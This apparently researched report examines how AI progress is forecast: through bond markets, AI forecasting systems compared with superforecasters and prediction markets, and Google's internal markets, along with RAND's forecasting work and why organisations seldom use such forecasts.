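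If the releases made transformative AI seem closer, the simple theory predicts a rise in bond yields. To test whether the fall was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year, and measured the changes around those dates. After adjusting for the many kinds of bond they examined, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time for a 30-day window. The weaker 30-day result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the finding, because a longer window includes more unrelated news. GPT-4's release four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed is another reason for caution, though leaving out any single date changed the results little.

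They then used Metaculus to sort the releases. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Yields did not rise around the second group, perhaps because those releases were not really bad news about AI progress. The forecast probability of human-level intelligence before 2040 still rose by an average of half a percentage point around them.

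Under the simple theory, the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Across 30 releases, that would lower expected growth by 1.5 points, which is most of the growth in a normal year. Andrews and Farboodi accept that these figures are surprisingly large and that the theory's assumptions may be wrong. A falling chance of extinction or abundance can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity equally, and the price of long ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-linked ones.

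The estimated effect also depends on which model releases are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two companies with open models, so the disagreement depends partly on which open models to count. If Björkegren is right, bond traders may be reacting more to who will profit from AI than to when AGI will arrive.

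### Whether AGI would raise rates at all

The most serious objection is that AGI could lower interest rates. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi's explanation is that AI may shift wealth towards shareholders, while the people who set the price of safe bonds depend on wages that AI could reduce. Those people would save more to insure against lost wages, just as a worker might buy a contract on AGI.

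Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, so rates would rise if the wealthy expected to become much richer. This argument fails if rich people save most of what they gain, as in another model that Andrews and Farboodi discuss, because their extra savings would push rates down. Chow and colleagues also argued that growth of 30% could not happen without benefiting the whole economy, but this is weaker against Maresca's model, where growth is only 11%.

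Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Growth may bring goods that don't exist yet, and someone who expects to be able to buy a treatment in 2035 that adds twenty healthy years has a good reason to save for it. Andrews and Farboodi list models with new goods among those in which faster growth need not raise rates.

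Yields might also fall because faster growth would make the US government's debts easier to repay. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern.

In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in interest rates. Investors may not share those expectations, or they may share them while the effects on rates cancel out. Maresca's work allows for effects in either direction. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives, which pushes rates up. An observer who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't convert a bond yield into a date for AGI.

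## AI systems as forecasters of AI progress

Skilled forecasters are scarce and expensive, so few questions about AI get a careful forecast. AI systems could remove that obstacle. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published by Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, describes a test in which a system from the company FutureSearch was asked whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. At $8 per question, forecasting all 172 questions in the XPT would cost less than $1,400, which is less than LEAP pays one expert for a year.

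Speed also allows more thorough research. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take a skilled person a week. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. (De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.)

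### How a machine forecaster works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model research a question separately. Each chooses its searches based on what it has already found, then gives a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for points on which the ten disagree, such as how often similar events have happened, and searches for evidence to settle them. If the supervisor reports high confidence in its revised forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten.

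The last step is a statistical correction, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. It uses the extremizing formula that researchers apply to human crowds, with a = 1.73, which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

| Forecast | Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten copies | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor's version | 0.1125 |
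| Complete system | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

The supervisor helped only because it could search. A model that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own without searching gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the simple average. The statistical correction made the largest difference, and without it the system would have scored slightly worse than the superforecasters. When the superforecasters' median was also extremized, the system still scored better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

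### The newest comparisons with people and markets

The fairest comparison comes from Metaculus, which gives AI systems ("bots") and ten of its best human forecasters ("Pros") the same questions before anyone knows the answers. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It forms a bot team by combining the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the tournament's other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) lists the bot team's scores against the Pros, where zero means the teams did equally well.

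| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams assigned to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros did. A score of −0.26 means that the two teams did almost equally well, and the difference could easily be luck. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

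These results don't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring, the teams shared only 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros could have had a real lead of several points.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still ranked superforecasters above every model. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute added that the results were more consistent with parity than with the models being better.

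Comparisons with markets are less favourable to AI systems. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 322 actively traded contracts, forecasting each at five dates. It had a Brier score of 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market price. A weighted average of the two, with one-third weight on the system and two-thirds on the price, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not. In a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 and the price 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to show which was more accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a much wider gap in people's favour, with the Metaculus community scoring 0.084 and the best language model it tested scoring 0.161.

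### Why the comparisons disagree about parity

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI forecaster. Metaculus also enters simple bots of its own, which combine a standard model with a news search and a fixed prompt. Spring 2026 was the first time none of them reached the top ten. Purpose-built systems now outperform them, so a study of ordinary language models can find a large gap between AI and human forecasters even though the best AI systems are close to the best people.

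Tests on questions that already have answers carry another risk, because a system may find the answer while searching. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a system forecasting as if it were July 2024 whether Alphabet's shares would reach $190 by December could search for analysis of the share price and find an article that reports what happened. They estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked such information. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question heavily flagged for leaks, the score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leaks probably don't explain the system's success.

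ForecastBench prevents answers from leaking into AI forecasts by collecting the forecasts before the questions resolve. But its human forecasts all come from a single round in July 2024, so people and AI systems have answered different questions. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), counts 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters and as many as 3,076 for AI systems. The benchmark adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's score on the same questions. The superforecasters beat the market price by 0.017 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022, a difference far too small to rank them.

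Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the human scores are old. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. The criticism is sound, though the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Metaculus addresses the first objection by using current Pros, but not the second, because it forms the Pro team by combining individual forecasts afterwards. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

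Access to market prices also affects the ForecastBench results. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms, and participants can see the platform's price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. The index below is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after the adjustment for difficulty. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores about 50.

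| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were reliably worse than the market price. None was reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Most of the baseline models' apparent skill on these questions therefore came from traders. Alur and colleagues' better system depends less on traders. On 76 market questions, it scored 0.085 without seeing any prices, compared with 0.096 for the prices (lower is better).

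Many important questions about AI have no actively traded market. A system that forecasts well by adjusting an accurate market price may do much worse without one, for example on a question about AI research in 2032.

### The dispute over the LEAP forecasts

LEAP's panelists forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median dates, published in February 2026, were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

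Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* called this description misleading because many of the forecasters who gave early dates had also argued that the result would mean little. They noted that the human scores were old and that many questions were about weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgment. One added that new systems entered every two weeks, so one would eventually pass by luck. The full report included such doubts, but the blog post said only that people debated the significance of the achievement.

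The objection is fair, because predicting when AI will beat a benchmark is different from predicting when it will replace human forecasters. Even so, AI systems had roughly caught up by July 2026, which suggests that all three of the panel's medians were too late.

### The missing scores on AI questions

Nobody appears to have published a separate score for machine forecasters on questions about AI's capabilities or effects. Metaculus lists AI as one of 17 categories in its spring tournament but reports no result for it. If the categories were equally common, only about six of the 99 shared questions would concern AI, too few for a useful score. Some of those would be about companies rather than capabilities or effects, like the tournament's question on whether OpenAI would file for an IPO by mid-March. Alur and colleagues include market questions about AI and technology but also report no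 separate score for them.

The closest evidence comes from *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), which tested whether language models could predict how named AI systems would perform on a benchmark. The models ranked 77–80% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But ranking two existing systems is much easier than predicting how much the next one will improve. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) collected language models' forecasts of benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. All the models forecast gains, but of very different sizes, and the study has no outcomes yet to compare them with.

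Skill at general forecasting may not carry over to forecasting AI progress. In the XPT, superforecasters were as accurate as experts across all the resolved questions, but they gave much lower probabilities than experts did to the AI advances that happened. Machine forecasters could easily make the same mistake. Metaculus's standard prompt for its bots includes a reminder that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for elections and wars, but following it would have made most past forecasts of AI benchmarks worse.

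The statistical correction could then increase the error. If a system gives a rapid advance a 20% chance, extremizing with a = 1.73 lowers this to 8%. If the advance happens, the Brier score rises from 0.64 to 0.84. An organiser could choose a different correction for AI questions, but would need a record of scored AI forecasts to set it.

The same gap makes individual forecasts hard to use. Astral Codex Ten's writer asked both commercial systems how likely a US–China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, would be. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The writer, whose allies were campaigning for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the systems' area of skill, and admitted that this looked bad. Without scores on comparable questions, readers have little basis for trusting or dismissing the two numbers.

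Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may depend much less on chance than the result of a football match does. If so, a forecaster who understood both AI and economics extremely well might predict it far better than anyone does today. But a good record of predicting elections a month ahead wouldn't show that an AI system has such understanding.

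### Training data that ends before the newest systems

A language model's training data ends at a certain date, and AI may change a great deal before anyone uses the model to forecast. According to Alur and colleagues, the training data for OpenAI's o3 ends on 31 May 2024. The FrontierMath benchmark came out that November, so without search, o3 would have no information about the benchmark or about its own score on it, which was more than ten times the previous record.

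Searching fixes much of this problem. In the live test on 64 markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.100 with search. Without search it scored 0.361, which is far worse than always answering 50%. But a search can find only what people have published, and companies often know their next model's scores months before publishing them. Search also may not correct a model's outdated estimate of the pace of progress. A model trained mostly on text from years when benchmark records rose slowly might look up the latest record correctly and still predict too small an increase.

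Language models' knowledge of particular AI systems is also tied to the systems' names. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* cites work by Zeng and Papailiopoulos in which a language model was better at filling in missing benchmark scores when it saw the systems' real names. This knowledge is least available for newly released systems.

One advantage of older training data is that researchers can test a model on events after its cutoff date without worrying that the answers were in that data. The newest model's data covers more about current AI, but fewer questions have resolved since its cutoff, so its forecasts are the hardest to check.

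### Errors that copies share

Machine forecasts are cheap, so an organiser could run a thousand copies of a model and treat them as a panel. Averaging their forecasts would remove the random variation between runs, but not the mistakes that every copy makes.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) found that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search improved the Brier score from 0.152 for a single run to 0.142. The gain from averaging n runs is proportional to 1 − 1/n, so ten runs achieve nine-tenths of the possible improvement, and an unlimited number would reach only about 0.141. The remaining score comes from real uncertainty about the events and from errors that all the runs share.

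Different models tend to make the same errors, so combining their forecasts helps less than combining independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors. By the formula for effective sample size used earlier for correlated questions, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (the paper gives 1.3), and a thousand are equivalent to only about 1.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar problem when language models graded text. All nine models were wrong on about 5% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The problem may get worse as models improve, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models have more strongly correlated errors.

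In the Metaculus tournaments, making a team of bots larger did little to improve its forecasts. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. In the summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the team of the top ten, mainly because the larger team included many weaker bots.

Shared errors also make a panel of AI forecasters look too certain. Disagreement among LEAP's experts shows that informed people see the future of AI differently, but if ten copies of one model all answer between 8% and 12%, the narrow range shows only that the model gives consistent answers. The close agreement between FutureSearch and Preseen on respiratory infections is weak evidence of accuracy because both companies' systems may rely on similar models and news.

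A machine forecaster is therefore most useful to a group whose errors differ from its own, as when Alur and colleagues combined their system with market prices. An organiser with 15 human experts would probably gain more from adding one good AI system than a hundred copies of it. But this benefit shrinks if the experts get their evidence from the same models, and De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI for research. An organiser could keep the human forecasts more independent by collecting them before showing anyone the machine's answer, but experts could still consult a chatbot first.

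## Use by AI companies and governments

AI companies and government bodies have commissioned forecasts about AI, and some have cited them in public. But there appears to be no public example of a forecast from a market, crowd or expert panel changing a decision about AI. Showing this would require evidence that someone would otherwise have chosen differently, and organisations make most of these decisions in private. If forecasts had changed five decisions, and each case had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that outsiders had heard of none.

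### Google's two internal markets

*The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwarz, 2024) describes two internal markets: Prophit, which opened in 2005, and Gleangen, which Schwarz created in 2020 as a Google engineer. Prophit's markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives, such as the number of Gmail users. About a third of Prophit's markets were just for fun. Traders competed for $10,000 in prizes each quarter.

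Prophit did once change a decision, though not one about AI, according to Bo Cowgill, one of its founders. Its traders thought Google was very unlikely to hire a certain senior executive on time, a goal the company had set for six quarters running. After an executive joked about the forecast at a company meeting, management made what it called hard decisions and completed the hire on time. Because Cowgill helped found Prophit, his account isn't independent evidence of how much the market mattered.

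The market prompted the hire, which also made its forecast look wrong. If the price had been 10%, the forecast would have received a poor Brier score, even though it was useful. Traders who expect managers to respond will bid the price up in advance, which weakens the warning.

Gleangen's first markets were about the pandemic, including when offices would reopen and vaccines would arrive. By late 2022, about 15,000 employees (8% of the company) had placed a bet, and more than 1,000 traded each month. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) describes the prices on Gleangen's first 200 yes-or-no questions as fairly accurate. Any employee could write a question, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that most people were terrible at it.

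In 2022, Schwarz and the leaders of the teams behind LaMDA, Google's language model at the time, set up a forecasting contest on language models, with prizes. Traders forecast, for example, how large the next LaMDA would be and whether Google would build a language model into Gmail by spring 2023. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's executives scrambled to respond. Employees who worked closely with language models were much less surprised than management.

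The contest had failed to pass on what those employees knew. Schwarz concludes that its questions were about the wrong company, because executives would have wanted forecasts about Microsoft's products and OpenAI's next model. Questions about competitors also avoid most of the secrecy and office politics that surround a company's own projects.

This is plausible but untested. Google's employees couldn't see OpenAI's plans, so they might have forecast the size of its next model no better than outsiders. Their advantage was having used a good chatbot before the public did. A question about how many people would use a rival's chatbot within three months of its release might have made better use of that experience.

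Gleangen later became an official project of Google's behavioural economics team, which was still running it in August 2024. That summer, an Anthropic employee announced that the company had launched an internal market with a "focus on decision-makers". Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from it.

### What Gleangen's creator now thinks markets are good for

In an essay for Asterisk (2026), Schwarz lists five possible uses for public markets: monitoring known risks, interpreting news, planning for policy changes, checking leaders' claims and producing new information. Schwarz judged 6,797 (3.5%) of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket potentially useful, and found risk monitoring the strongest of the five uses. During the 2026 Iran war, for instance, shipping companies and energy traders had clear reasons to follow the odds. But a risk usually has to be in the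 news before it attracts enough traders to give a useful price, so these markets seldom provide early warning.

Prediction markets on AI could produce new information, but Schwarz thinks the existing ones are not good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. There are a few dozen of these markets, with $25 million of trading, in which traders predict which company will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly version covers too short a period for most decisions and relies on Chatbot Arena's votes.

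Schwarz proposed asking better questions as a remedy. In an interview with Collier in *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz defined a good question as one on which forecasters keep changing their minds as they do more research. But Schwarz doubted that the markets were still worth their costs, because people could get much of the same information from a chatbot. Schwarz now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

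### Forecasts in AI companies' safety work

The clearest published example from an AI company is in the system card for GPT-4, the safety document that OpenAI released with the model in 2023. OpenAI worried that the launch would speed up a race between companies and lower safety standards, so it recruited expert forecasters to predict how the launch's timing, publicity and sales method would affect measurable signs of such a race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would both reduce this risk.

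OpenAI commissioned forecasts and cited them. In the passage, OpenAI says that worry about a race was one reason it spent months on safety work before the launch, but it doesn't link the forecasts to any change in its plans. Most of the forecasts can't be scored, because they covered different ways of launching GPT-4 and OpenAI could use only one.

Companies can follow their published safety frameworks without forecasts from prediction markets or expert panels. According to Sarma and colleagues, these frameworks call for stronger protection once a model demonstrates a specific dangerous capability, so a company needs a test result to apply them. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluate models, but neither appears to have published a case in which a market or panel forecast changed what it tested or advised.

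### The RAND Forecasting Initiative

The RAND Forecasting Initiative was a more direct source of crowd forecasts for the US government. A Georgetown University research centre started the programme as Foretell, a University of Maryland laboratory continued it as INFER, and RAND took it over in 2024. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions about technology, geopolitics and policy.

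Staff at the RAND Forecasting Initiative took requests from RAND researchers and the policymakers they support, then broke each broad topic into questions that could be resolved, according to the initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) had developed this approach for Foretell in *Future Indices*. They described three possible futures for the AI industry and US–China relations, then asked the crowd about indicators such as trade between the two countries and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants (Axios, *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, 2020). The resulting forecasts can be scored, but officials still have to judge what a rise in trade or grants implies about the future they care about.

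A forecast about AI policy can mislead officials who overlook the question's exact wording. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave an 11% chance that the US would impose new export controls or restrictions explicitly targeting the development of frontier AI models by the end of July 2026. The June 2026 order that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models may not count, because it restricted access rather than development. An official who read the 11% as the chance of any major intervention would have been badly prepared for that order, however the question resolved.

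The best-documented commissioned forecast concerned export controls on chipmaking equipment. Ying Yi Dang, a RAND technology fellow, wanted to know whether China could build its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its crowd of forecasters whether a Chinese organisation would produce one type of high-volume machine before 2026 and a more advanced type before 2030. Dang planned to compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts and use the crowd's forecasts to help shape policy proposals.

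RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* came out in May 2026, after forecasting closed in November 2024. It compared the crowd with a Delphi group and found the Delphi group slightly more accurate, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026). Only the first deadline had passed by then, and one outcome can hardly show which method is better. An official could have used the raw forecasts in 2025, but RAND published the comparison only after the first deadline.

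*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) says that a US government body also requested forecasts on several security topics, including China's AI technology. The stated purpose was to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. The overview does not name any decision that these forecasts changed.

In May 2025, RAND (2025) aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) listed it among RAND's activities as late as March 2026. The programme has since closed, and its website is a read-only archive that gives no reason for the closure.

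Other groups have offered policymakers forecasts that, as far as is known, they had not requested. Aldred's report for Metaculus describes AI Pathways, a project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The project's workshops brought together AI experts, policy experts and professional forecasters to estimate, for example, how likely governments would be to restrict computing power after a serious warning sign. Metaculus hoped later workshops would be more directly useful for policy decisions, and asked readers how useful this one had been.

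### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

Sarma and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that the infrastructure for forecasting AGI is immature. Resolved forecasts are scarce, benchmarks soon become too easy or leak into training data, and outsiders have little current information about what companies' models can do. Small teams build the most influential statistical models of AI timelines, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them.

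Benchmarks can also lack independence. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This arrangement makes a record score on FrontierMath weaker evidence of general progress, though it doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access.

The review rates the trend towards earlier AGI dates as a highly robust signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and statistical models. It gives its lowest rating to forecasts of any particular year. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. Their independence is doubtful, since forecasters read the same news and, as the review acknowledges, share social networks and incentives that can lead them to make the same errors.

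Sarma and colleagues say officials underuse forecasts partly because few forecasts show how the officials' own choices would affect the outcome. Of the review's eight recommendations, the first three are for decision-makers and the other five are about the infrastructure.

| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| Use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date | Include early AGI among the contingencies that agencies prepare for |
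| Decide in advance what would prompt a review of plans | AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own |
| Connect forecasts to choices | Ask how timelines would change under different investment or diplomacy |
| Bring in more methods and disciplines | Involve econometricians and historians of technology |
| Test influential models independently | Have outsiders challenge their assumptions |
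| Fund continuous, independent testing of AI | Add new questions every month and keep some secret |
| Monitor progress more often than once a year | Follow several indicators in real time |
| Measure how far AI is automating AI research | Have AI companies keep records in a standard form |

The recommendation on reviewing plans may soon be tested. If the length of software task that AI can complete keeps growing at its late-2026 rate, it will reach two working weeks around March 2027. But the review doesn't specify how reliably AI must complete such projects, so officials could disagree about whether AI had reached that milestone. It also advises against automatic responses, noting that AI has passed many earlier milestones without any dramatic change in policy. Unless agencies at least commit to a date and an agenda for reviewing plans, the next milestone could also pass without dramatic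 policy change.

Conditional questions may not increase use as much as RAND hopes. OpenAI's forecasters answered questions about choices the company faced, with no documented effect on its plans. Metaculus has also tried conditional questions about policies, and Asterisk reports that the intended users did not adopt them.

### Why organisations make little use of forecasts

A forecast has practical value only if some possible answer would change a decision. Suppose an agency can spend $10 million on a team to test AI models, and that a dangerous model would cause $200 million more damage without the team. The team is worth its cost if the chance of such a model is above 5%. Experts who say 10% and experts who say 40% disagree sharply, but both estimates support hiring the team.

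Now suppose the agency believes the chance is 20%, and a new study is equally likely to put it at 2% or 38%. At 2%, the agency would save $10 million by not hiring the team and accept $4 million of expected damage, for a gain of $6 million. Because that result has a 50% chance, the study is worth up to $3 million. Schwarz applies the same test to company markets, which have to cost less than their information is worth, and cites *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a report for the AI lending company Upstart.

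Organisers can also ask experts about policy options. In a RAND Delphi study, 16 experts rated 11 legal and policy approaches to preventing catastrophic harm from AI. The experts considered nearly all the approaches desirable but thought mandatory measures were politically unrealistic in the US, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). Such ratings are more directly relevant to an official's choice than a forecast date for AGI, but they can't be scored in the same way.

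Confidentiality is harder to solve. Before creating Gleangen, Schwarz worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company, and built a prototype market on its safety measures. A vice-president said the forecasts would help different parts of the company understand the measures, then objected that the division was trying to restrict that information. An AI company would face the same conflict if it ran a market on whether its next model could help someone build a weapon. The employees with the best evidence might not be allowed to discuss it, and others could infer test results from the market price. Leaks are a realistic concern. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* cites the charges against a Google engineer over bets on company data.

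Managers may also prefer not to see public odds on their plans. If a market gives a project a 15% chance of finishing on time, its manager can't later say that nobody saw the delay coming. A manager who wants to look good could bet on success to raise the price, and even honest employees tend to be hopeful about their employer. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google employees trading in the company's internal markets were too optimistic, especially on days when its shares rose.

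Betting law only partly explains the limited use of prediction markets. Google wanted to open Prophit, its internal prediction market, to the public, and in 2010 its staff lobbied the CFTC with support from Microsoft and Yahoo. After the financial crisis, there was little support in Washington for looser rules, and the project lost its engineers and closed in 2011. But the law had not prevented Google from running the market internally. Public exchanges now handle billions of dollars a month, yet they still offer few AI contracts useful for making decisions.

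Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, list reasons to doubt the accuracy of company markets, including few traders, weak incentives and bettors with ulterior motives. Schwarz offered the Gleangen prediction market to the teams that forecast Google's need for data centres. Too high a forecast could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and too low a one could leave important products short of computing power. Most of the managers accepted that the market would make their forecasts more accurate. The main obstacle was that they cared more about being able to explain and adjust the forecasts, which they also used to decide which products would get scarce capacity. Schwarz partly blames the way Gleangen was offered, without enough attention to what the managers needed.

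*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes that intelligence agencies add forecasts to their existing techniques, such as scenario planning, without replacing them. Analysts should find this easier to accept, but it will also be harder to tell whether a forecast changed their advice.

### Whether low demand is reasonable

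Managers and officials may be right to pay little attention to forecasts about AI, which are less reliable than most. Schwarz told Collier that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on such questions. AI took only weeks to reach the score that LEAP's median expert had forecast for 2030 on difficult programming problems. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts on many subjects for more than ten years, most of them free to read, with what Schwarz calls minimal institutional impact.

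An official who followed RAND's advice would seldom need to know whether AGI was more likely in 2032 or 2045. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures mainly on capabilities that AI has already demonstrated, basing help for workers on job losses and wage changes that have already appeared, and supporting research whatever the timeline.

But forecasts may be valuable to an organisation as a whole even when demand for them is low. Google's data-centre managers stood to gain little personally from better accuracy, even though errors could cost the company a lot of money. A government department may have the same problem if its staff get no credit for preparing early and would take the blame for an unnecessary programme.

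Some preparations also take so long that officials can't wait for evidence before starting them. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance need years of legislation and administrative work. If that takes four years, an official has to decide now whether large job losses are likely by 2031. An official who ignores the published forecasts still relies on some expectation about AI, even if only that the next four years will resemble the last four. Ignoring the forecasts is reasonable if that expectation is more accurate, but officials rarely record their expectations in a form that anyone could score.
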